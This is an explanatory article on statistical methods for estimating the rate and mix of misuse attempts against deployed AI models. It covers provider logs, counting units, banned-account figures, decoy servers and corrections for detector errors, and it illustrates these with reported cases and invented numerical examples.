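# Estimating how often and in what ways a deployed AI system is misused when attackers adapt

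## What is being estimated and why attackers make it difficult

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid uses such as fraud, hacking and building weapons, but some people attempt them anyway. Misuse estimation means working out how many such attempts a company faces in a given period, what kinds they are, and how both will change when the company adds a safeguard. Its methods come partly from statistics and partly from the risk analysis that governments developed for terrorism, where the opponent can also watch the defences.

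### The model, its provider and the logs

A deployed model is one that people outside the development team can use, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its reply. The provider is the company that offers the model. Large providers employ specialists to deal with misuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a team that includes experts in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

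Requests usually pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can record them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes classifiers that label text by type of harm and severity. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, developers who build products on its models can also attach a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each of their users. Without these identifiers, thousands of people using a developer's product may appear to the provider as a single business customer.

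Providers' logs are incomplete, partly by design. Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither prompts nor responses after it returns the reply. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that safety systems compatible with this arrangement have judged each interaction on its own, although some serious risks show only across several. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the same reason for keeping prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models for 30 days, a rule in force since June 2026. For other models on its API, Anthropic does not retain conversations by default but may keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* adds that the company may keep the classifier scores of flagged chats for up to seven years.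 An analyst who looks back a year may therefore find the flagged conversations but not the surrounding traffic, and so be unable to search that traffic for what the classifier missed.

A misuse attempt is an effort by a person or group to get a deployed model to help with something its provider prohibits, whether or not the effort succeeds. The text of a request does not always show whether it is a misuse attempt. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems without the owner's authorisation but permits security research that the owner has authorised, so two users may send identical requests when only one is attempting misuse. The policy also states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so refusals cannot all be counted as misuse attempts. Definitions differ between documents, and one published safety case (a structured argument that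 a system is safe enough to deploy) counts a much narrower class of efforts. If a provider rewrites its rules, the number of attempts can jump even if users behave as before.

### Attempts, detected attempts, successful attempts and harm

A single figure for "misuse" may refer to any of four quantities. Attempts are all the efforts that fit the definition of misuse. Detected attempts are those the provider's detector flagged; the detector is usually a classifier, with or without human review. Successful attempts are those in which the model gave the prohibited help. Harm is the resulting damage in the world. The table shows a hypothetical month with 1,000 attempts.

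| | Model gave the help | Model did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the attempt | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Detector missed the attempt | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An attempt can succeed even if it is detected, or fail without being detected. The detector caught 30 attempts that succeeded anyway, perhaps because the flag came after the reply, and missed 330 that failed. If it also flagged 400 innocent conversations, the provider would see 1,000 flags. That equals the true number of attempts, but only because the 400 wrong flags offset the 400 missed attempts. A small change to the detector would make the two totals differ.

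The detected attempts are also a poor sample of all attempts. In the invented month, 5% of detected attempts succeeded, compared with 17.5% of missed ones, so an analyst who extrapolated from the detected attempts would estimate 50 successes in total when there were 100. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a scheme for assessing how likely malicious use of an AI system is, describes this as a selection effect, in which any systematic difference between detected and undetected cases biases the analysis.

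Harm is harder to estimate from the logs than the other three. Of the 100 people who got help in the example, perhaps two go on to do damage, and the provider cannot see it happen. Goldstein and Sastry point out that in influence operations it is often hard to tell whether a single output is malicious without knowing how it spreads and whom it reaches. Testing the model for dangerous abilities is not enough to estimate harm either. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, analysing its frequency and analysing its consequences. A test of what a model can do identifies the hazard but only partly determines its frequency, which also depends on whether attackers find the model worth using, given its cost, the skill it requires and the chance of getting past existing defences. The consequences depend on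 who the attackers are and whether the model gives them anything new.

### Attack rate and attack mix

The discussion below relies mainly on two summaries of the attempts. One is the attack rate, which is the number of misuse attempts per unit of time or traffic, for example 300 a week or 15 per million conversations. The choice of unit matters for a growing service because if traffic and attempts both double, the weekly rate doubles while the rate per million conversations stays the same.

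The attack mix is the share of all attempts that falls into each category, with the shares adding up to one. The categories may describe the attempt's purpose, its method or the type of attacker. Multiplying the overall rate by a category's share gives the rate for that category. Shares alone can mislead, because one category's share rises when attempts in another fall. Suppose there are 300 attempts a week, of which 180 concern fraud, 90 computer intrusion and 30 weapons. If the fraud attempts fall by half, the total drops to 210 and the share of intrusion rises from 30% to 43%, although there are still 90 intrusion attempts.

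Providers need the two figures for several decisions, which tolerate different amounts of error. To staff a review team, a manager needs the attack rate and the number of false alarms, and can tolerate an error of 20% in either direction. Setting a detector's threshold, the score above which it raises a flag, requires more accuracy. A lower threshold catches more attempts but also flags more innocent users, and the right balance depends on how common that category of attempt is and how much harm a miss would do. The mix also helps direct red-team tests, in which people attack a system with the provider's permission to find its weaknesses, because observed use can correct testers' expectations. Goldstein and Sastry give the hypothetical example of testers who expect terrorists to ask a model for help with chemistry, when they actually ask for help with logistics.

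The most demanding use of a misuse estimate is to support a claim that risk is low. This requires a credible upper limit on the rate as well as a best guess, and the claim may depend on a category of misuse with no examples in the logs.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

An analyst usually starts with some information, such as records from an earlier model or the judgement of people who study fraud. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining beliefs based on this information with new data. The prior is the probability distribution held before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible state of affairs. The posterior is the distribution held afterwards, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*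 (2010) describes the method as a way to update expert beliefs with observations in terrorism risk analysis, where data are scarce.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks that fraud makes up either 10% or 40% of attempts on a new product, and gives these possibilities prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Reviewers then pick one attempt at random, and it turns out to be fraud. The likelihood of that observation is 0.1 under the first possibility and 0.4 under the second. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.16, makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior is then 0.5 for each possibility, so one observation has moved the analyst from fairly confident to undecided.

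The posterior now serves as the prior for the next observation. If a second random attempt is also fraud, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the posterior becomes 0.2 and 0.8. This step assumes that both attempts came from the same unchanging mix. If the provider had introduced a safeguard between the two draws and fraudsters had reacted to it, 10% and 40% would no longer describe the population from which the second attempt came, and the posterior would be wrong without any sign of error in the arithmetic.

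### Floods and attackers

For some dangers, it is reasonable to assume that the source does not change. Engineers who plan a flood wall use decades of river levels to estimate how often the water will reach a given height. A gap in the wall would let water through, but it would not cause heavier rain upstream. The wall affects the damage from high water but not its frequency, so the old records stay useful after the wall is built.

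Brown and Cox (2011) observe in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers differ from earthquakes and tornadoes because they can work out from a defender's spending where to strike. A common formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. The National Research Council rejects this simple product for intelligent adversaries, because they look for places where vulnerability and consequence are high, and so the threat changes whenever the defender hardens a target. Analysts then have to estimate the three terms jointly.

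It also affects where a defender should put resources. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) separates uncertainty caused by chance from uncertainty caused by a hostile party. In the paper's model, a defender facing chance does best by concentrating resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while a defender facing a hostile party does best by spreading them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site.

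A non-strategic attacker is one whose behaviour does not depend on what the defender does, while an adaptive attacker changes method, target or effort in response to defences. A skilled fraudster who uses the same method every day, whatever the provider changes, is therefore non-strategic. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) places such an opponent at level 0 of a ladder of strategic reasoning, and an analyst can assess the opponent's likely actions from historical data, expert opinion or both. For an adaptive attacker, the analyst has to derive the probabilities of attack from a model of the attacker's choice. A defender may face either kind, and *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) allows for both in one model.

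Some research on AI misuse explicitly assumes that attackers do not adapt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), for example, tries to forecast misuse at deployment from tests run beforehand. For each of 19 dangerous substances, the researchers drew 100,000 test queries independently from a fixed prompt, so no query depended on the model's answers to earlier ones. A real user whose request is refused may rephrase it, go to another provider or give up.

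The size and direction of the error from this assumption depend on what attackers do next. Suppose that each week people make 100 attempts by method A and 20 by method B, and a tenth of each succeed, for a total of 12 successes. A new safeguard then cuts method A's success rate to 1%. If nobody changes behaviour, the provider can expect three successes a week, one by method A and two by method B. If half of the people using method A switch to method B, it can expect 7.5. If that half give up instead, it can expect 2.5. Switching from a defended method or target to another is called displacement. According to the National Research Council, analyses of terrorism that leave out switching tend to overstate what a defence achieves, and those that leave out deterrence tend to understate it. In the model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007), more defence may also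 lead an attacker to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or to try less, because attacking is less rewarding.

An estimate from past logs therefore describes behaviour under past defences. It carries over to new defences to the extent that attackers don't change their behaviour in response. Logs collected under unchanged defences give little help in judging this, because a fraudster who would switch methods if the defences changed can leave the same record as one who wouldn't. The estimate can go out of date even if the defences stay the same because, as Goldstein and Sastry note, attackers' intentions and capabilities change.

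The analyst first counts the attempts in the logs, corrects the counts for detector errors, updates the attack rate and attack mix with Bayes' rule, and allows for kinds of attack that nobody has yet recorded. The analyst can then use adversarial risk analysis, which models an opponent's decision under uncertainty, to forecast how attackers will respond, and can check that forecast against what they do when defences change. The figures go into a risk calculation only after these steps.

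## Counting misuse attempts in the logs

A provider's log records requests, and a single misuse attempt may consist of one request or many thousands. Before counting, the analyst has to choose a unit and a set of categories. They also have to find out how the provider learned of each case, because that determines which attempts can be counted.

### The unit

The smallest unit is the request, which is one input to the model. A request and its reply together are often called an exchange. A conversation is a series of requests that belong together. An account is the identity under which a customer logs in or pays. An actor is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts, and a campaign is what an actor does in pursuit of one goal. A misuse attempt is an effort by a person or group, so it comes closest to a campaign. But the log contains only requests and accounts, so investigators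 have to infer actors and campaigns from clues such as shared payment methods, internet addresses and timing.

An analyst could count one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as almost 300,000 requests, 5,380 accounts or one actor. Over ten days, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, relayed its customers' requests to Anthropic and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the requests came through fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent an average of about 56 requests, fewer than six a day, which would not be unusual for a single person.

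Moonshot's customers also had purposes of their own. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on a targeted individual and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. An analyst who attributes every request to the actor behind the account would count this one as Moonshot's, and would have to read the request to find the customer's separate misuse attempt within Moonshot's.

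The choice of unit can even change which operation ranks as larger. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, rotated through 273 accounts in ten days and sent 770,609 exchanges through a system that used Claude to clean up reasoning copied from Claude. This operation had more than twice as many exchanges as Moonshot's ten-day relay, but Moonshot's used about 20 times as many accounts.

Actors may also share accounts. Some accounts in the pools that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi because the companies used the same resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is hard to recognise from a single request. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert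 data analyst looks harmless, and its purpose becomes clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

The table shows an invented month in which one company copies the model on a large scale while many small operators attempt fraud.

| Purpose | Actors | Accounts | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 (80%) | 60 (15%) | 1,200 (6%) |
| Computer intrusion | 9 (18%) | 40 (10%) | 3,800 (19%) |
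| Copying the model | 1 (2%) | 300 (75%) | 15,000 (75%) |
| Total | 50 | 400 | 20,000 |

Fraud has the largest share of actors and the smallest share of requests. Which column to use depends on the decision. An engineer planning computing capacity for the classifiers needs the requests column, and a team that handles appeals needs the accounts column. Someone forecasting how attackers will respond to a safeguard needs the actors column, because actors decide whether to switch methods or give up. For example, if the company copying the model stops, three quarters of the requests disappear at once.

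For the same reason, its 15,000 requests are not independent pieces of evidence. If the analyst entered them into Bayes' rule one by one, they would become almost certain of an attack mix that largely reflected one actor's habits. Mistakes can also come in groups. In NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, an executive at the Argentine financial firm Belo describes how Anthropic closed more than 60 of the firm's accounts, apparently after a false alarm, and later restored them. Counting accounts instead of decisions would turn this one apparent error into more than 60.

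Counting conversations requires a rule for where each one ends. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up decoy AI servers to record attacks. On the more elaborate decoys, they treated all requests from the same internet address and client software as one session until 30 minutes passed without a new request. Under this rule, someone who returns after a 40-minute break counts as two sessions, and two people who share an address and use the same software may count as one.

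Attribution takes investigators' time, so the actor behind most accounts will remain unknown. A provider can still store an identifier at every level, so analysts can regroup the old counts when an investigation links accounts that had seemed separate.

### Categories

The shares in the attack mix must add up to one, but real cases often belong in several categories. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. Some of its operators used dating personas to win a target's trust before proposing a fraudulent investment, so a single conversation with a victim could count as both a romance scam and an investment scam.

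Suppose that, of 100 attempts, 50 involve only fraud, 30 involve only intrusion and 20 involve both. Fraud is then present in 70% of attempts and intrusion in 50%, which add up to 120% because the mixed attempts count twice. An analyst who gives each attempt a single main category could report anything from 50% to 70% for fraud, depending on how reviewers classify the mixed attempts. Splitting each mixed attempt equally gives 60% for fraud and 40% for intrusion. Counting labels instead of attempts gives 58% and 42%, because 70 of the 120 labels are fraud. Putting mixed attempts in their own category gives 50% for fraud only, 30% for intrusion only and 20% for both.

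Any of these rules can work if the analyst applies it consistently, because a change of rule looks exactly like a change in attackers' behaviour in the data. The safest approach is to store every label that applies and calculate the shares afterwards. Using a separate category for each combination of labels counts each attempt once and loses no information, but the number of combinations grows quickly as labels are added.

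Security researchers often use ready-made schemes from MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE ATT&CK is a database of what cyberattackers do, arranged by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage) and technique (how). MITRE ATLAS does the same for attacks that involve AI systems. A shared scheme lets organisations compare their counts, but its categories still overlap. Elzer and colleagues list one kind of probing for files under the tactics of execution, discovery and collection, so a count by tactic would include it three times.

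Some cases don't fit any category. When Elzer and colleagues sorted the prompts that reached their decoys, "other" was the second-largest class at the main text-generation address, with 6,977 of about 53,000 prompts. These contained only 18 distinct texts, among them random strings and the word "ping". Without an "other" class, reviewers must force odd cases into the nearest category, and the scheme will appear to cover everything. Reviewers who have one should keep the original text and a short description with each case, so that they can create a new category later and recount the old cases under it.

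### Routes into the log

A provider may learn of a misuse attempt from a classifier, a user's report, its own investigators or another company. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) distinguishes the company's proactive detection from user reports. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam network after receiving a lead from WhatsApp.

Each route detects some attempts more easily than others. A classifier finds the kinds of misuse its developers had in mind. Users can report only what they see. A messaging company is well placed to notice scams that rely on messages, but not someone writing malware alone. Investigators who trace shared payment details between accounts will find groups more easily than individuals.

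A provider that doesn't record how it found each account can mistake the results of a good tip for a surge in misuse. Suppose a classifier finds 40 fraud accounts in April and another 40 in May, and in May a tip leads investigators to 60 more that the classifier had missed. The monthly total rises from 40 to 100. If the provider recorded how it found each account, an analyst can see that the classifier's count stayed level and that the whole increase came from the tip. The 60 accounts may have been active for months, so the provider should also record when each account was active separately from when it found the account.

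### A year of banned cyber accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, counted attackers' techniques in accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat intelligence team had identified the accounts. The researchers selected 832 with enough detail to work out the techniques, so the study covers only well-documented cases. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

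The median account used 16 techniques, and the average number of observations per account is 16.7, so each observation probably records that an account used a technique, regardless of how often. If so, an account that asked for malware once counts the same under that technique as one that asked every day.

The most common family of techniques was developing attack tools, which appeared in 574 accounts (69%). Of these, 560 (67.3% of all accounts) used Claude to develop malware. Techniques for evading defences appeared in 84.4% of accounts. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving deeper into a network after breaking in. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because an account can appear in many categories.

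Shares of observations do add up to 100%, but they make lateral movement look rarer. It appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations, because each account's weight is spread over all its techniques. The 6.5% is the better figure for estimating how many attackers a safeguard against lateral movement would affect.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which sums ratings of how threatening the actor appears, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an actor used was a much weaker indicator of risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled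 cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that scored 100 used 30 techniques, comparable to many medium-risk actors. It stood out for how it had Claude chain the steps together, a behavior that has no entry in ATT&CK.

Guru and colleagues then compared the two halves of the year. The median number of techniques was 16 in both. Account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while attack tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The researchers interpret this as a modest shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out inside networks. The share of accounts with risk scores of medium or higher changed much more, rising from 33% to 56%.

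The way accounts were selected limits how well these figures describe attackers in general. An account banned after a single suspicious request leaves little to match to ATT&CK, so the median of 16 is probably higher than it would be for all banned cyber accounts. The category shares may also be skewed. For example, if 300 of 10,000 banned accounts (3%) used the model for lateral movement, and investigators documented 18% of those in detail but only 8% of the others, the study would contain 54 accounts with lateral movement and 776 without. The share in the study would be 6.5%, more than twice the true figure. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the real selection favored such accounts, or how strongly.

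Better detection may also have contributed to the rise in risk scores, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An invented example shows how much detection would have to improve to explain the whole rise. Suppose 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers are active in each half-year, and the provider always documents 200 of the low-risk ones. If it documents 100 of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 255 in the second, their share of documented attackers rises from 33% to 56%, although the attackers have not changed. The provider would have to detect about two and a half times as many higher-risk attackers within a year. That is a large improvement, but a company developing new classifiers might achieve some of it.

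The scores also draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could affect both which accounts enter the study and how they score. Guru and colleagues point to the growing number of requests for work inside networks as evidence of a real change. The shift in techniques supports their view, although it is much smaller than the shift in scores.

### Totals of banned accounts

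The 832 accounts are a tiny fraction of those Anthropic banned. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
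| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The number of bans depends on the provider's rules and effort as well as on what users do, so these figures don't establish that misuse fell by more than a third in early 2025 and then grew almost eightfold in early 2026. In 2025 Anthropic gave violations of its Usage Policy as the grounds for bans. In 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy, so many of the people banned that year may only have wanted to use Claude from a country where it is not sold.

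Many users break the rules on access to Claude. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), a Russian trade-press article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, puts their share of the company's revenue from January to September 2026 at 5–7%, including people who resold access without permission. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic is trying harder to find them, for example by checking the time zone on a user's computer.

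Anthropic publishes no breakdown of the bans by reason, as *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes. The article also mentions a user who lost an account within 15 minutes of signing up, before sending any messages. If that is accurate, the total includes accounts that were never used to make a request.

Faster enforcement can also raise the total number of banned accounts even if misuse doesn't change, because banned actors open new accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. If an actor always needs one working account, a provider that takes ten days to detect and ban each account will ban three in a 30-day month, while a provider that takes one day will ban 30. The second provider's total is higher because it is doing a better job against the same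 actor.

In other respects the totals are too low, because they leave out attempts that the provider missed or answered with a refusal or a warning. Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic overturned about 11% of the bans that users appealed, up from about 3% in the previous half-year, but users appealed only 3.5% of all bans. The 11% probably overstates the error rate among all bans, because an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with thousands of other accounts. However, some innocent users will have moved to another service instead of appealing.

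### Published cases

OpenAI publishes case studies of the misuse it has stopped, which it counts by network. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. The company often describes a "cluster" of accounts without saying how many it contained. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI did not disclose the number of accounts in its October 2026 report.

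Treating the cases as a sample would give a misleading attack mix. The seven cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comprise four covert influence operations, two scams and one operation that targeted people in the United States. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two influence operations, the report on the Cambodian network adds a scam, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* adds two more influence operations. Influence operations thus account for eight of the twelve cases. That proportion reflects what OpenAI investigated and thought worth publishing, so an analyst can't infer that two thirds of misuse attempts on ChatGPT are influence operations. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its September 2026 report, which describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical.

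Case studies are more useful for showing what a count misses. In one of the February cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's log therefore contains a failed attempt, although the operation apparently took place elsewhere. OpenAI could connect the attempt to the operation only because the user came back.

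The details of a case often come from the attackers, who may not be truthful. OpenAI could not verify the scammers' own figures for how many targets they had and how much they earned. According to CNA, the operators of the Russian influence campaign asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. An analyst can use such material to add categories to a classification scheme or to link accounts, but should not take numbers from it without outside confirmation.

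### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy with no legitimate users, so its operator doesn't have to separate them from attackers. Elzer and colleagues built decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, but had no model behind them. They ran each of two versions in a commercial data centre and on a university network for 84 days, from June to September 2026. The simpler version gave fixed answers, while the more elaborate one stored earlier requests and could do basic arithmetic. The four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

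Very few of these were misuse attempts in the sense used here. About 79% were only queries about what software or models the server offered. 56,063 were requests to run a model, mostly trivial tests such as arithmetic. Elzer and colleagues found just 19 prompts that sought harmful content. Other visitors attacked the server itself, for instance by trying to mine cryptocurrency on it. Some of the scanning probably came from legitimate research services that index the internet.

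Honeypots record only the people and programs that search the internet for unprotected servers, so they miss a fraudster who pays for a ChatGPT subscription. A decoy's location also matters, since 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. The count again depends heavily on whether the unit is an address or a request. The median address sent two or three requests to a decoy, but one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of all the interactions in the study.

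The decoy's behaviour also affects the count. The simple version received 203,303 interactions and the elaborate version 87,584, although almost the same number of addresses contacted each. Elzer and colleagues think that the trivial prompts were probably tests of whether the server worked and what model it ran. A visitor who asks for a sum and gets an irrelevant fixed answer may leave without revealing a further purpose, so the small number of harmful prompts may partly reflect how unconvincing the decoys were. Some zeros in the results come entirely from the design, such as the lack of observed lateral movement, which the decoys were not built to allow.

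## Correcting the counts for detector errors

Most users of a real AI service are innocent, unlike those of a decoy server, so the analyst has to correct the count of flags for false alarms as well as missed attempts.

Sensitivity is the share of real misuse attempts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent uses that it flags. Medical papers often report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The aim is to estimate prevalence, the share of all conversations that are misuse attempts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below treat each attempt as one conversation.

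### Why most flags can be false

In a hypothetical month, a service handles 10 million conversations and its detector flags 0.15% of them, or 15,000. The detector catches 80% of real attempts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.10% of innocent conversations (its false positive rate). Almost all of the 10 million conversations are innocent, so the detector raises about 10,000 false flags. The other 5,000 or so flags are real attempts, which means roughly two thirds of all flags are false.

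If misuse were common, nearly all of the same detector's flags would be correct. If half of the 10 million conversations were misuse attempts, it would flag 4 million of those attempts and only 5,000 innocent conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis, compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

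### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Write p for the prevalence, s for the sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and q for the share of conversations that the detector flags. Real attempts contribute s × p to the flagged share, and innocent conversations contribute f × (1 − p), so

q = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + p × (s − f)

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The true prevalence equals the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Machine learning researchers also call it the adjusted count method, as in *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian tendencies in language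 models.

For the invented month, the formula gives (0.0015 − 0.0010) / (0.80 − 0.0010), or about 0.063%. That is roughly 6,260 attempts, of which the detector caught 5,010 and missed 1,250. The raw count of 15,000 flags was more than twice the true number.

Now suppose the false positive rate is really 0.12%. The estimate drops to 0.0003 / 0.7988, or about 0.038%, which is 3,760 attempts. Two extra false flags per 10,000 innocent conversations cut the estimate by 40%, while lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 70% raises the original estimate by only 14%. If the false positive rate were above 0.15%, the formula would give a negative number of attempts. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains that such an impossible result rules out that combination of error rates for the data.

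A survey in East Africa shows how much the error rates matter. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

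Detecting rare misuse requires testing on many innocent examples. To measure a false positive rate of 0.10% to within 0.02 percentage points, an analyst must run the detector on about 100,000 innocent conversations. Typical tests are much smaller. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial service that screens messages for harm, found no false positives among about 115 harmless English messages in the payment fraud category. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3.2%. In the worst case the test allows, if 1% of messages were harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct.

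### Checking the flags and the rest separately

It takes less work to correct for false positives by having people read a random sample of the flags. If reviewers read 600 of the 15,000 flags and find 200 real attempts, the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are right) is about 33%, give or take four percentage points. The 15,000 flags then contain between 4,400 and 5,600 real attempts. This estimate is more accurate than one based on testing the detector on 100,000 innocent conversations, provided that the reviewers can recognise real attempts.

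*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to 1.5 million messages that people sent to chatbots in 2023. The study counted mistreatment of the model, which includes insults as well as attempts to override its rules. Its two detectors, a list of word patterns and the harassment labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, together flagged 3.0% of messages. An AI judge checked samples of the flagged messages, giving an estimated precision of 39.5% for those flagged only by the word list, 35.0% for those flagged by both detectors and 8.1% for those flagged only by the classifier. Applying these figures to the three groups reduced the estimate from 3.0% to 0.90% of messages.

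Precision does not measure how much misuse a detector misses. Zeng and colleagues looked at 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four that should have counted, so 0.90% is probably too low an estimate of mistreatment in the broad sense. Estimating the misses requires a sample of unflagged conversations, and the sample has to be large when misuse is rare. In the invented month, the 1,250 missed attempts are among 9,985,000 unflagged conversations, or about one in 8,000.

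*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) carried out both parts on police reports to find out how many car crashes in Texas involved a pregnant person. A keyword search picked out 6,840 of about five million reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. After comparing the model with human readers, the researchers applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to the 6,840, of which about 78% were real cases. Among all five million reports, only about one in a thousand was a real case, so a tiny error in the estimated false positive rate would have made the corrected count badly wrong.

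To estimate how many cases the keyword search had missed, the model screened a random sample of 499,306 of the remaining reports and flagged 45. People checked 42 of these and confirmed 14, which implies about 148 missed cases in the whole collection. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, of which the keywords had found 97.3%. Keywords would probably find a smaller share of AI misuse, because attackers, unlike police officers writing "pregnant" in a crash report, have good reason to avoid words that trigger a detector.

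### Correcting the attack mix

Detectors make more mistakes in some categories than in others, so their errors distort the estimated mix of attacks as well as the total. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the word list flagged 0.79% of messages for profanity, its largest category, and 0.43% for jailbreaks (attempts to make the model ignore its rules). The judge upheld only 11.5% of the profanity flags it checked, compared with 82.4% of the jailbreak flags. After the correction, jailbreaks were the largest category, at 0.35% of messages.

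Detectors also put real attempts in the wrong category, and a confusion matrix records how often. Each column covers one kind of conversation, and its entries give the share of those conversations that receive each label. The table shows an invented example.

| | Fraud | Intrusion | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it fraud | 70% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Detector labels it intrusion | 10% | 60% | 0.08% |
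| Detector does not flag it | 20% | 35% | 99.90% |

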